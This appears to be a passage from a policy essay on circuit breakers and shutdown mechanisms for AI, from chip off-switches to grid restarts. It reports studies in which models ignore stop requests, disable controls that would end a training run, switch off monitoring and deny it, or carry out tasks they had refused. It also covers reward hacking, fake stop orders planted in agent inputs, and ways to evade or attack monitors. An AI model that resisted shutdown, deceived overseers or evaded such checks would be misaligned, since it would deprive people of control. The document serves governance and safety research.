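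Some contradiction remains for shutdowns that are both international and destructive. Suppose a real worldwide emergency occurs once a century and the breaker also trips by mistake once a decade. It would halt the world's systems eleven times a century, ten of them needlessly. If every halt did the same damage, the breaker would be worth having only if it prevented more than eleven times the damage of one halt in the real emergency. Gruetzemacher would allow a measure once an incident does roughly as much harm as the measure would. That rule works for a person who is almost certain the emergency is real, but it would set the trip point of an error-prone breaker far too low.

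Requiring several countries to agree before a halt would reduce the number of needless halts. If ten countries each raised a false alarm once a decade and any one of them could trigger the breaker, the world would have about one needless halt a year. If a second country had to raise its own alarm within an hour, and false alarms were independent, a needless halt would occur about once in 10,000 years. Countries that bought the same monitoring software could lose nearly all of this benefit, because a fault in it could set off all their alarms at once.

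Gruetzemacher allows an exception for an incident that has already damaged people's ability to contain it. He suggests that if officials can no longer reach the operators of power stations or networks, protocols might need to make shutdown the default. This would be a fail-safe design, but a storm or an ordinary cyberattack can also cut communications, so it would be dangerous to trigger a worldwide shutdown on lost contact alone.

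### Shutting down the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper that Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice. It assumes that a hostile AI system has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. It considers three options: shutting down the internet, releasing other AI programs against the system, and detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics.

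The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer analysed three ways to disable it.

| Target | What the government would have to do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Make nearly all the largest network providers withdraw their routes at once | Most of these providers are probably outside the United States |
| Domain names | Shut down the root servers, which 12 organisations run | Stored copies keep most names working for about a day |
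| Physical connections | Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points, 600 cables and many private links |

Networks find each other by announcing which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers withdrew these announcements, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. Monitoring systems would probably notice such a large anomaly and might automatically reverse it. Controlling only the providers based in the United States might be enough to isolate the country from the rest of the world, and this could be done without foreign consent.

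The domain name system translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Vermeer considers it the easier target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in US territory and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

Vermeer judges it impossible to disconnect the entire physical network in any useful time. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. But satellites, connections within countries and the private networks of large companies would still work.

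A shutdown by any of these methods would do enormous harm because people use the internet to run industrial equipment, payments, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces. The shutdown would also contain the AI system but not remove it, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer's most serious doubts are about an opponent clever enough to find new routes. An accident would not involve one, so some of these doubts don't apply. Ordinary shopping agents probably depend on domain names as much as people do, and they would not look for another way to communicate. But stored names take a day to expire, which is far too slow to stop a fast loop. Withdrawing routes might work faster, if the government had already arranged control over the providers. Even then, cutting off everyone's internet to stop some of the agents on it would be far out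 of proportion to most accidents.

The other options are even less suitable. Vermeer estimates that damaging electronics across a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 nuclear explosions, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Programs built to compete with a rogue system for computing power, or to hunt it down, are still speculative and could themselves get out of control. Using them in an accident would also add more fast-moving AI systems to a problem that such systems had caused.

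Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, and that planning with other countries before a crisis could make better options available. His study left out measures that act more locally, such as splitting networks or cutting power to data centres. These are closer to what a circuit breaker would do, and countries that had prepared them together would have less need for a worldwide shutdown.

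### Off-switches in AI chips

A switch inside the chip could work wherever the chip was. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each AI chip. Each block performs a simple operation that the chip needs, such as directing data, but only if someone has recently authorised the chip's use.

To obtain authorisation, a block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which falls by one with each operation. The block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. Each licence is valid for only one random number, so the owner can't reuse an old one. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

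Petrie chose a design that needs no stop signal because a signal might never reach a chip in an unknown location, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The many blocks protect against tampering, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Several parties could each hold part of the signing key, so that no country could authorise chips alone. The number of signatures required would also determine how many refusals would cause a halt. If three of five countries had to sign, three refusals would stop the chips. If all five had to sign, any one country could stop them, whether because of a real emergency, a mistake or a trade dispute. Petrie mentions national regulators and countries in an international agreement as possible authorisers,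 but does not say how they would decide.

The design is poorly suited to fast accidents. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a lost connection or, if necessary, deliver licences on storage devices before legitimate work stops. Refusing to renew a licence would therefore usually take effect far too late to stop a fast loop. Chips in a runaway loop would use up their allowance faster than idle chips, but probably not much faster than in normal use, because data centres try to keep expensive chips busy. The switch could still help keep systems off after a faster breaker had tripped.

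It also stops everything on the chip, including work unrelated to the incident. A chip that limited only its connections with other chips would come closer to breaking the coupling, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no such chips exist. It also describes hardware off-switches as largely theoretical, and quotes Petrie's warning that companies need years to design new chips and even longer to replace old ones. An off-switch using the security hardware in existing chips could arrive sooner, but Petrie expects it to be more vulnerable to physical attacks.

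Foreign buyers would have good reason to object. Whoever controlled the keys could shut down their data centres, and a manufacturer could build in a hidden way to copy their data. Petrie proposes that auditors check the design and take apart a sample of finished chips. The keys would also need protection, because a thief could issue unlimited licences and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Backups in several countries would guard against destruction but would give thieves more places to steal the keys from. Governments that did not trust these safeguards might buy or build chips without the switch, which would weaken a halt most in the countries where foreign authorities had least influence.

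### When AI research becomes the loop

Companies increasingly use AI systems to develop the next generation. If each generation speeds up work on its successor, development becomes a feedback loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Because companies compete, progress at one puts pressure on the others to speed up their own loops. People might then no longer have time to understand one generation before the next arrived, which could lead to an accidental loss of control even if every system followed its instructions.

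Suppose the first generation of AI systems takes six months to develop, and each generation makes work on the next 1.5 times as fast. The second takes four months, the third less than three, and the sixth only about 24 days. A month-long safety review would fit easily within the first cycle but would take longer than the entire sixth cycle. These numbers are invented, and shortages of chips, electricity or experimental data could slow the loop. But if development did speed up this way, reviews at fixed dates could fall behind, so it makes more sense to schedule them by what the systems can do.

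In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools because society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

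Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the labs wanted governments involved. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. The comparison is slightly too pessimistic, since OpenAI paused some of its training on its own that summer. But a company that can pause for a few weeks after an embarrassing incident may still be unable to wait while its rivals overtake it.

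Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a more specific arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies and the companies would coordinate checkpoints based on their systems' capabilities. Perez records that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators. If competitors also accepted them, each company would have some evidence that the others were keeping to an agreement.

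Unlike an automatic breaker, a coordinated pause of this kind depends on people to decide when to start it and when the evidence is good enough to resume. Automation helps in a market crash because it acts faster than people can. Research cycles last weeks or months, so people have time to decide, but commercial pressure gives them a reason to decide that a checkpoint has not been reached. Companies could guard against this by agreeing that training stops automatically if a model passes a set score on the evaluators' tests, and restarts only after a joint review.

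Such a rule would be a circuit breaker for research, but companies could game it. They might train a model to score just below the limit, or hurry to finish large training runs before reaching the limit, as investors hurry to sell before a trading halt. Evaluators would need access to unfinished models and the freedom to change their tests. The rule would also have to cover companies in China and elsewhere, or those outside it would have a chance to catch up whenever it halted work.

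### The channel between the United States and China

At the end of September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House text uses "SI" (superintelligence), President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The difference could cause confusion if the governments later had to define which systems the channel covered.

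In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China alert channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal the two governments were developing.

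Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in China that month. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The unwritten principle would be hard to verify, and it doesn't cover civilian agents.

The announced channel carries warnings and does not commit either country to stopping anything. A joint breaker would also need a shared trip point and authority for operators to act on the other country's signal. Trump's public position makes such an agreement unlikely for now. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

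A channel for warnings could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had attacked a Chinese company instead. The US government could not have warned China in time, because OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until after it had ended. But China could have used the channel to report the intrusion and ask whether it came from an American laboratory. US officials could then have told the laboratories what to look for. This might have identified the agents sooner and made China less likely to treat an accident as an attack by the US government.

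## Do breakers work when control is lost slowly or the system resists?

Circuit breakers and warnings between governments both depend on a person or system detecting a change. In what Gruetzemacher calls slow capture, people lose control of AI over several years, and there may be no change sharp enough to detect.

### Control lost over years

Slow capture is close to gradual disempowerment, an idea from Kulveit and colleagues (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and the economy, culture and the state can each move away from what people want. Chin and colleagues quote their description of people left "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

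*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the slow loss of control into steps. People first hand important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way of regaining it. Delegation alone doesn't prove that control is being lost, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the arrangement. The danger is losing those options, which could happen while everyone remains prosperous.

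In a hypothetical benefits office, AI decides 10% of claims at first, and the share rises by one percentage point a month, so after five years it decides 70%. A breaker designed to trip on a sudden jump would never trip. If it did trip after five years, when the remaining staff could handle only 40% of claims, most claimants would have to wait for their money. They would demand an immediate reset and would probably get it.

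A more ambitious breaker might measure the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but engineers could not set a trip point on it. Sienicki and Sienicki define such a gap, but they point out that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate.

### Agents that drift in small steps

A single agent can go wrong gradually too, within minutes instead of years. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback for a team. It searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves them to a working file and sends the summary with the raw customer data still in it. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak private data.

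Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn this record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". They used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from each level to the next. From these estimates, the monitor calculates the chance that an agent will commit a violation within its next few steps, and it intervenes when that chance passes a limit. Because the monitor tracks accumulated risk, it can intervene even when risk builds gradually.

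In 72 further runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught about half of the violations and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe runs. Showing it the three most recent steps raised its false alarm rate to 47% and helped it catch hardly any more violations.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the type of task almost determined the outcome. Agents committed violations in all 100 runs that involved research and communication and in 80 of 100 that involved handling data, but in only 6 of 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, regardless of what the agent did, would have performed about as well as the monitor, catching about 97% of the violations in the full set and wrongly flagging about 12% of the safe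 runs. The experiment is good evidence that some tasks are much riskier than others, but weaker evidence that a monitor can predict drift within a task.

The tasks were also simulated, and nearly all the runs used one model, Claude Sonnet. The monitor recorded which tools an agent used but not what it wrote, so it may have counted an email as a leak even if the agent had removed the private details. At its measured error rate, it would interrupt nearly 120 of every 1,000 safe runs. That would be tolerable if a person only had to approve an email each time, but not if each interruption ended the task.

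Some drift starts after an agent has correctly refused a request. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refuse a harmful task in words and later carry out parts of it, often starting with a harmless step such as inspecting a file. The program that runs the agent doesn't treat the refusal as final, so the agent keeps planning. Developers could make the refusal a trip point that ends the task.

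### Limits on dependence, drills and expiry dates

An institution could also measure how dependent on AI it has become. For the benefits office, the most useful measure is the share of claims that staff could still handle without AI. Suppose the office decides that this share must never fall below 60%, enough for the most urgent cases. If the share starts at 100% and loses a tenth of its current value each year as people leave or forget how to do the work, it reaches 59% after five years. An automatic rule could then stop the office from giving AI any more work until it had trained or hired enough people. The AI already in use would keep running, so no claimant would lose out.

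This rule is still a circuit breaker, because it slows delegation at a set limit and people can reset it. A permanent ban on automating more than half of all claims would be closer to a rate limit, because it would always apply.

The office can only find out what its staff could handle without AI by having them try it in regular drills. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. A drill tests what would happen if a breaker tripped. No one has shown that occasional drills would preserve enough skill in an office that relies on AI.

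Expiring authorisations are another substitute. Gruetzemacher suggests them for robots, and the benefits office could do the same with its AI's permission to decide claims, which would lapse every year unless officials renewed it. This isn't strictly a breaker, because the permission lapses on a set date whatever the readings, but it does make people decide whether to keep using the AI. If the office can't function without the AI, though, officials will renew the permission every time. It would help to make renewal depend on the latest drill, and to let permissions lapse at one regional office at a time so that officials could realistically refuse to renew.

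None of these measures deals fully with dependence across a whole society. Ten hospitals might each pass a drill by calling in the same temporary staff, who could not work at all ten in a real emergency. A company that keeps people trained for work that AI normally does also has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues attribute gradual disempowerment to such incentives, so a voluntary limit would probably erode under them too. Regulators would have to impose the limit on all competitors and check their fallbacks together.

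### Systems that resist a stop

Even a well-placed limit might fail if the AI system works against it, and some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. This is much rarer when nothing in the scenario is designed to provoke it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting stop requests at various points into 150 recorded tasks and conversations. The models could check whether a request carried the operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% of those on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in conversations with real developers.

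Some of the models that failed to comply wrote that they were nearly finished or that the task came first. One treated a warning about its budget as a reason to work faster. On the software tasks, most carried on without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor checking for refusals would have missed them.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office tasks that they could complete through an official procedure or a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, a model could preserve a training run by disabling the control that was about to end it. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 test runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. Some shortcuts, such as taking another team's budget, had nothing to do with shutdown.

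The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not succeed. A breaker may create this situation by blocking an agent's work while the agent still has a task to finish. The program running the agent should therefore cancel the task as well as block the action. Biyani and colleagues found support for this in all three settings, where models complied most often when the request included a statement that the task had been cancelled.

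Perez cites a higher figure, roughly 16%, for resisting shutdown in benign scenarios. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that agents took some risky action, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data, in that share of scenarios built around shutdown or restrictions. The figure does not measure how many agents sabotaged a switch. The average across all the motives tested was 20.9%, so the threat of shutdown led to less misconduct than most other pressures did.

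A breaker can stop an accident even if a small share of agents resist it. If every agent in the hypothetical loop from earlier sections received a stop request and 1.4% ignored it, R would fall from 1.2 to about 0.02. The highest rate Biyani and colleagues found was 47.5%, in one model that could not check signatures. At that rate, R would be 0.57 and the loop would still die out. But an adversarial system with hidden copies might persist if even one copy survived.

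The tests by Biyani and colleagues also depend on asking the model to stop, which a breaker doesn't have to do. As Perez explains, the program that carries out the model's requests is conventional software, so an operator can stop it by revoking a credential or closing a connection, whatever the model outputs. To resist, the system would first have to get other credentials or another program, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

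Training can make resistance more likely. Perez cites Orseau and Armstrong (2016), who showed that a system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruptions, or to seek them out, if it is interrupted repeatedly. If tripping a breaker during training lowers the model's score, the model may learn to stay just below the breaker's limit. Developers could reduce this risk by not scoring interrupted attempts.

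### Acting before the cause is known

Responders may not know whether an incident is accidental, which calls for a quick reset, or adversarial, which calls for containment until somebody has verified that the system is safe. Wrongly resetting the system and wrongly containing it are not equally serious mistakes.

| Response | If it is an accident | If the system is adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the cause is clear | The loop keeps growing | The system has time to spread |
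| Cut, then reset quickly | A short interruption | The system resumes and may have learned how the breaker works |
| Cut, then hold until checked | A longer interruption than necessary | Contained, if the cut reached every copy |

Responders should therefore disconnect the system without waiting for a diagnosis, as they would in an accident, and complete the checks needed for an adversarial system before reconnecting it. Let p be the probability that the incident is adversarial, D the damage if an adversarial system restarts, and H the extra cost of staying disconnected until the checks are finished. If the checks would prevent that damage, staying disconnected is worthwhile when p × D is greater than H. If D is $500 million and H is $2 million, p only has to exceed 0.4%. For a system as important as a payment network, H might be $200 million, and with the same D, p would have to exceed 40%.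 This makes the rule very hard to follow for entrenched systems, though it is easy for systems that little else depends on.

How activity changes after the cut is some evidence of whether the cause is an accident or an adversary. In the invented loop, cutting a third of the contacts should make activity fall by a fifth each cycle. If activity returns through an unknown channel, responders have reason to suspect an adversary. But queued requests can also keep an accident going after the cut. OpenAI's agents built a new message board after losing the first, although they seem to have been trying mainly to understand how a test scored them.

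A system's silence is also weak evidence that the infrastructure is safe to restore. Gruetzemacher expects a contained adversarial system to stay hidden, which would tempt people to restore the infrastructure too soon. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their monitoring and then denied it, so asking the system is no more reliable.

### Attacks on the breaker

A breaker can become a target. The Triton attack of 2017 targeted the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which were separate from the controllers that ran the plant and were meant to shut it down if conditions became dangerous. The attackers got through the plant's networks to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. A physical key on the safety controllers could have blocked changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming.

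The attackers could have disabled the shutdown system and then caused a dangerous fault. They failed because the controllers compared the code on their redundant processors, found a mismatch and shut the plant down. The plant had also shut down without explanation in June, but nobody recognised an attack, and it restarted with the attackers still in its network. They had about two more months before the August shutdown exposed them.

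The fail-safe design worked, but the quick reset after the first shutdown helped the attackers, which is another reason to keep a system shut down until someone has found the cause. A similar key could also protect AI breakers. If changing a trip point required a person to be physically present, neither an agent nor a remote attacker could raise it over the network.

Somebody might also trip a breaker on purpose. In the shopping market, a seller could run agents that switch back and forth between suppliers to make the marketplace pause just before a rival's sale begins. This would be harder if the breaker counted only agents that belong to verified customers.

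Faking a stop request to an agent can be even easier. Biyani and colleagues tested each model 32 times by hiding a fake emergency stop order in files and query results that agents read during their tasks. The table compares the results with the models' responses to genuine requests in the same set of software tasks.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature check available | Ignored a genuine request, no check | Obeyed a planted request, no check |
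|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that readily obeyed genuine requests were mostly also the easiest to fool. Nearly all the models obeyed genuine requests more often when those requests were signed. The results for planted requests come from runs without a signature check, so they do not show whether agents would have used one to reject the fakes. This uncertainty is another reason to enforce a stop through the program that runs the agent, which can reject every unsigned command.

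If each of two breakers fails to act one time in ten, and their failures are independent, both fail only one time in 100. But if both are fail-safe, a fault in either one halts the system, so there are roughly twice as many needless halts as with one breaker. Each breaker also needs credentials, updates and staff who understand it. A breaker that trips when a simple count reaches a fixed limit is easier to check than one that uses a language model as its monitor, and it gives an attacker less to manipulate.

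### Running closer to the limit

Operators may take more risks because they trust a breaker. Economists and psychologists call this risk compensation, and most of the evidence comes from road traffic. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, and that this cancelled out its benefit. In a 1980s trial in Munich, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply than drivers without them and had about as many accidents. But in 2003 Cohen and Einav found no significant sign that drivers compensated for US seat-belt laws, and the laws saved lives.

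The evidence is therefore mixed even for cars, and there is very little of it for companies that run AI agents. The nearest case may be OpenAI's decision to relax its safeguards in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI said it did this to measure the models' full ability, so its reliance on a sandbox may have made the decision easier without causing it.

Compensation matters less when the breaker works well. If a breaker stops nine out of ten runaway loops before they do serious damage, operators would have to cause ten times as many loops to cancel its benefit. If they believe it stops nine out of ten but it really stops three, 43% more loops would be enough. An untested breaker that people trust is therefore the most dangerous kind. Companies can guard against this by regularly tripping their breakers under realistic conditions, and by not giving agents wider permissions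 because they have a breaker.

A similar effect could occur nationally. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare food supplies and power systems for an emergency shutdown, partly so that leaders will be less afraid to order one. Leaders reassured by these preparations might also let essential services depend more heavily on AI.

### Cheap breakers or many stops?

Gruetzemacher argues for installing circuit breakers now because they require little political capital. Perez argues that a single kill switch cannot govern a technology whose control is divided among many companies and which may resist being stopped. These positions are more compatible than they sound, because Gruetzemacher proposes breakers at several scales and doesn't rely on them against adversarial systems. Perez wants a working way to stop an agent at every point where somebody could halt it, and many of those stops could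 be automatic.

Perez goes further in planning for stops that fail. He compares his approach to climate policy, which tries both to reduce warming and to prepare for the warming that happens anyway. For AI, preparing would include having backup ways to stop a system and ways to contain and repair harm already under way. Like Perrow, he regards failures in complex, tightly coupled systems as normal. Gruetzemacher also plans for recovery but says less about what to do if a breaker trips and the activity continues.

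They differ most over what makes stopping difficult. Gruetzemacher's claim that breakers cost little is plausible for a company that limits its own agents. It is much less plausible for slow capture, because limiting dependence on AI means giving up profitable uses years before anyone can point to harm. It is also doubtful when an agent's model, servers and tools belong to different companies, since each would have to pay for a breaker that mainly protects others. Perez's proposals fit these cases better, but they require laws that few countries have passed.

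## What does a halt cost, and how can operation resume?

Tripping a breaker can be expensive, even if installing one is cheap, as Gruetzemacher argues. The cost depends on how entrenched the AI is, because somebody has to do its work while it is off, and the longer an institution has relied on AI, the fewer people can do it.

In a hypothetical emergency department, 30 patients arrive every hour, and an AI helps nurses sort them by urgency. With the AI, the nurses can assess up to 36 patients an hour. The table shows what happens if a breaker stops the AI for four hours, both just after the department adopts it and years later, when experienced nurses have left.

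| | AI newly adopted | After years of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed per hour without AI | 27 | 15 |
| Patients waiting when the halt ends | 12 | 60 |
| Time to clear the queue afterwards | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Total extra waiting | 36 patient-hours | 420 patient-hours |

The hourly shortfall is five times as large in the second case (15 patients instead of 3), but the total waiting is almost twelve times as large, because a longer queue also takes longer to clear. The length of the halt matters even more. Doubling it from four hours to eight would quadruple the total waiting in the entrenched department to 1,680 patient-hours. A halt that is tolerable for an afternoon may therefore become dangerous if it continues overnight, and a slow restart can do more harm than the decision to stop.

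### When a halt is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher proposes that responders use a measure only once the damage to society reaches the same order of magnitude as the damage the measure itself would do. Under this rule, they wouldn't shut down a region's hospitals to prevent a minor billing error. He refers to damage society has already suffered, but a halt can only prevent future damage, so it makes more sense to apply the rule to expected damage.

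The rule must also allow for false alarms. Suppose AI agents at 20 hospitals arrange to transfer patients between the hospitals. When one hospital fills up, its agent sends patients to neighbouring hospitals, whose agents send patients on. A breaker detects a surge in transfers, which could be a runaway loop or the result of a serious road accident. A loop would do $100 million of damage if nobody intervened, counting harm to patients in money for simplicity.

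The region could freeze automatic transfers, which would cost $2 million and prevent $50 million of the damage. Halting all the hospitals' AI, including triage, would cost $20 million but prevent $90 million, because the agents also react to one another's published waiting times. Each measure costs the same whether or not the alarm is real, so its expected benefit is the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the damage prevented, minus the cost.

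| Chance the alarm is real | Freeze transfers | Halt all AI | Halt all AI, with backups ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$1 million | −$18 million | −$3 million |
| 10% | +$3 million | −$11 million | +$4 million |
| 30% | +$13 million | +$7 million | +$22 million |
| 90% | +$43 million | +$61 million | +$76 million |

If the alarm were certain to be real, Gruetzemacher's rule would permit the full halt, since $100 million is more than $20 million. At a 10% chance that the alarm is real, the full halt would do more harm than good. At 30%, it is better than doing nothing but worse than the freeze, and in this example it becomes better than the freeze only above 45%. Responders should therefore compare each measure with the next milder one as well as with inaction.

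The breaker described earlier, which tripped by mistake about 53 times for every real emergency, belongs in the 2% row. At that rate, even the freeze would lose money on average. The region would need a more reliable signal or a cheaper response, such as delaying transfers by a few minutes.

### Lowering the cost beforehand

The last column of the table assumes that the hospitals have prepared for a halt, which reduces its cost from $20 million to $5 million. The full halt is then better than the freeze if the chance of a real loop exceeds 7.5%. Gruetzemacher thinks the reassurance that such preparation gives leaders matters only in adversarial incidents, because breakers trip without anyone's permission. But someone has to set the trip point, and a region with good backups can tolerate a much more sensitive breaker.

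Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep essential services going when their AI is interrupted. They would have to provide only a minimum set by their sector's rules, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. US continuity rules for health care, banking and electricity already require organisations to plan for emergencies, but according to Perez none requires them to be able to deliver the service without AI. He also wants the supervising authority to have a plan for working without the systems it has ordered stopped.

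Minimum service may be possible even where reliance on the AI system is high. Suppose a paper checklist that identifies patients in immediate danger takes a quarter as long as a full assessment. Nurses who could fully assess 15 patients an hour could instead check all 30 of the hour's arrivals in half an hour, then use the other half to assess the seven most urgent. The remaining patients would wait a long time, but a nurse would have checked each of them for immediate danger.

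If the service is essential, the backup should not depend on AI. Switching to another company's model is easier, but that model may run in the same data centre or fail for the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when essential institutions share models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated. If all 20 hospitals chose the same second model, the breaker would also send all their traffic to it at once.

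Returning to an older version of the same model is useful when a recent update caused the problem. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back the training of one model in February 2026 after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended. He also cites a 2022 Microsoft standard that requires developers to describe their rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every place where the system runs. A rollback that takes a day would be too slow for an emergency department. An older version also can't fix a loop caused by how the agents interact. If the hospitals' previous agents responded to full beds in the same way, they would send patients around the same loop.

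Keeping staff skilled shortens the waits that a halt causes. If training and regular drills let the entrenched department's nurses assess 21 patients an hour without AI instead of 15, a four-hour halt would add 180 patient-hours of waiting instead of 420. The hospital has to pay for the training and drills every year, even if no breaker trips.

These preparations also make an accident less likely, because they loosen coupling. A hospital that can cope by itself for a few hours doesn't have to pass its problems to its neighbours immediately. Backups also give responders more choice about what to cut. If the hospital agents have the same reproduction number as the invented loop from earlier sections, 1.2, switching a third of them to manual work lowers it to 0.8 and ends the loop. Without backups, that cut would leave patients at a third of the hospitals without adequate triage, so officials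 would hesitate to make it. But a shared backup can create new coupling. Ten hospitals that all plan to divert patients to the same eleventh hospital would overwhelm it.

### How Spain and Portugal restarted their grids

Power engineers have long planned how to restart a system whose parts need one another to run. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it in *28 April 2025 Blackout* as the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. Rising voltage had caused generators to disconnect one after another. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that the decisive losses took less than a minute and a half, and that automatic load shedding in the last three seconds could not prevent the collapse.

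Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so a restart begins with black-start generators, which can start without it. *Parallel Power System Restoration* (2022) gives hydroelectric plants and thermal plants with backup fuel as examples. Black-start generators energise nearby lines and supply the power other stations need to start. Operators then reconnect customers gradually, because supply and demand must stay in balance throughout. They often divide the grid into islands and restart several at once, each around its own black-start generator. These generators are scarce, and an island can take longer to restart if it includes too many stations that need power from others.

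In Spain, the links to France and Morocco also helped, because protective devices had cut them quickly enough to keep both neighbours running. According to EIC (2026), a report by Catalan engineers, these live connections and the self-starting hydroelectric plants were essential for beginning the restart. Power Peak Digest reports that eight islands were operating in Spain by 15:30, although some first attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 00:22. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's national grid operator, reports that it had energised every transmission substation by 04:00 and restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00, more than 18 hours after the collapse.

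Returning customers can overload a newly restarted grid. Motors and other equipment draw a surge of current when they switch on, and demand then stays higher than usual for a while, for example because every refrigerator has warmed up. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) models this effect and separates critical customers from the rest. *SUGAR-R* (2019) describes software that simulates each restoration step on an up-to-date model of the grid before operators carry it out, and suggests corrections if the step would exceed an equipment limit or trip a protective device.

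The Spanish restart worked, but operators had to improvise some of it. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator, CNMC, called the recovery "swift and effective". CNMC also found that operators had to replace some power stations in the contingency plans because they were unavailable, and that nobody had ever fully tested the process. Digital Substation's summary of ENTSO-E's final report calls for compulsory black-start tests every three years or after significant changes to certain equipment. AI systems change far more often than power stations, so their restart plans would need more frequent tests.

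### Preserving evidence and removing the cause

Before restarting AI agents, staff need a way to log in, communicate and read records that doesn't depend on the halted systems. They should also restore the breaker and its monitoring before they restart any agent.

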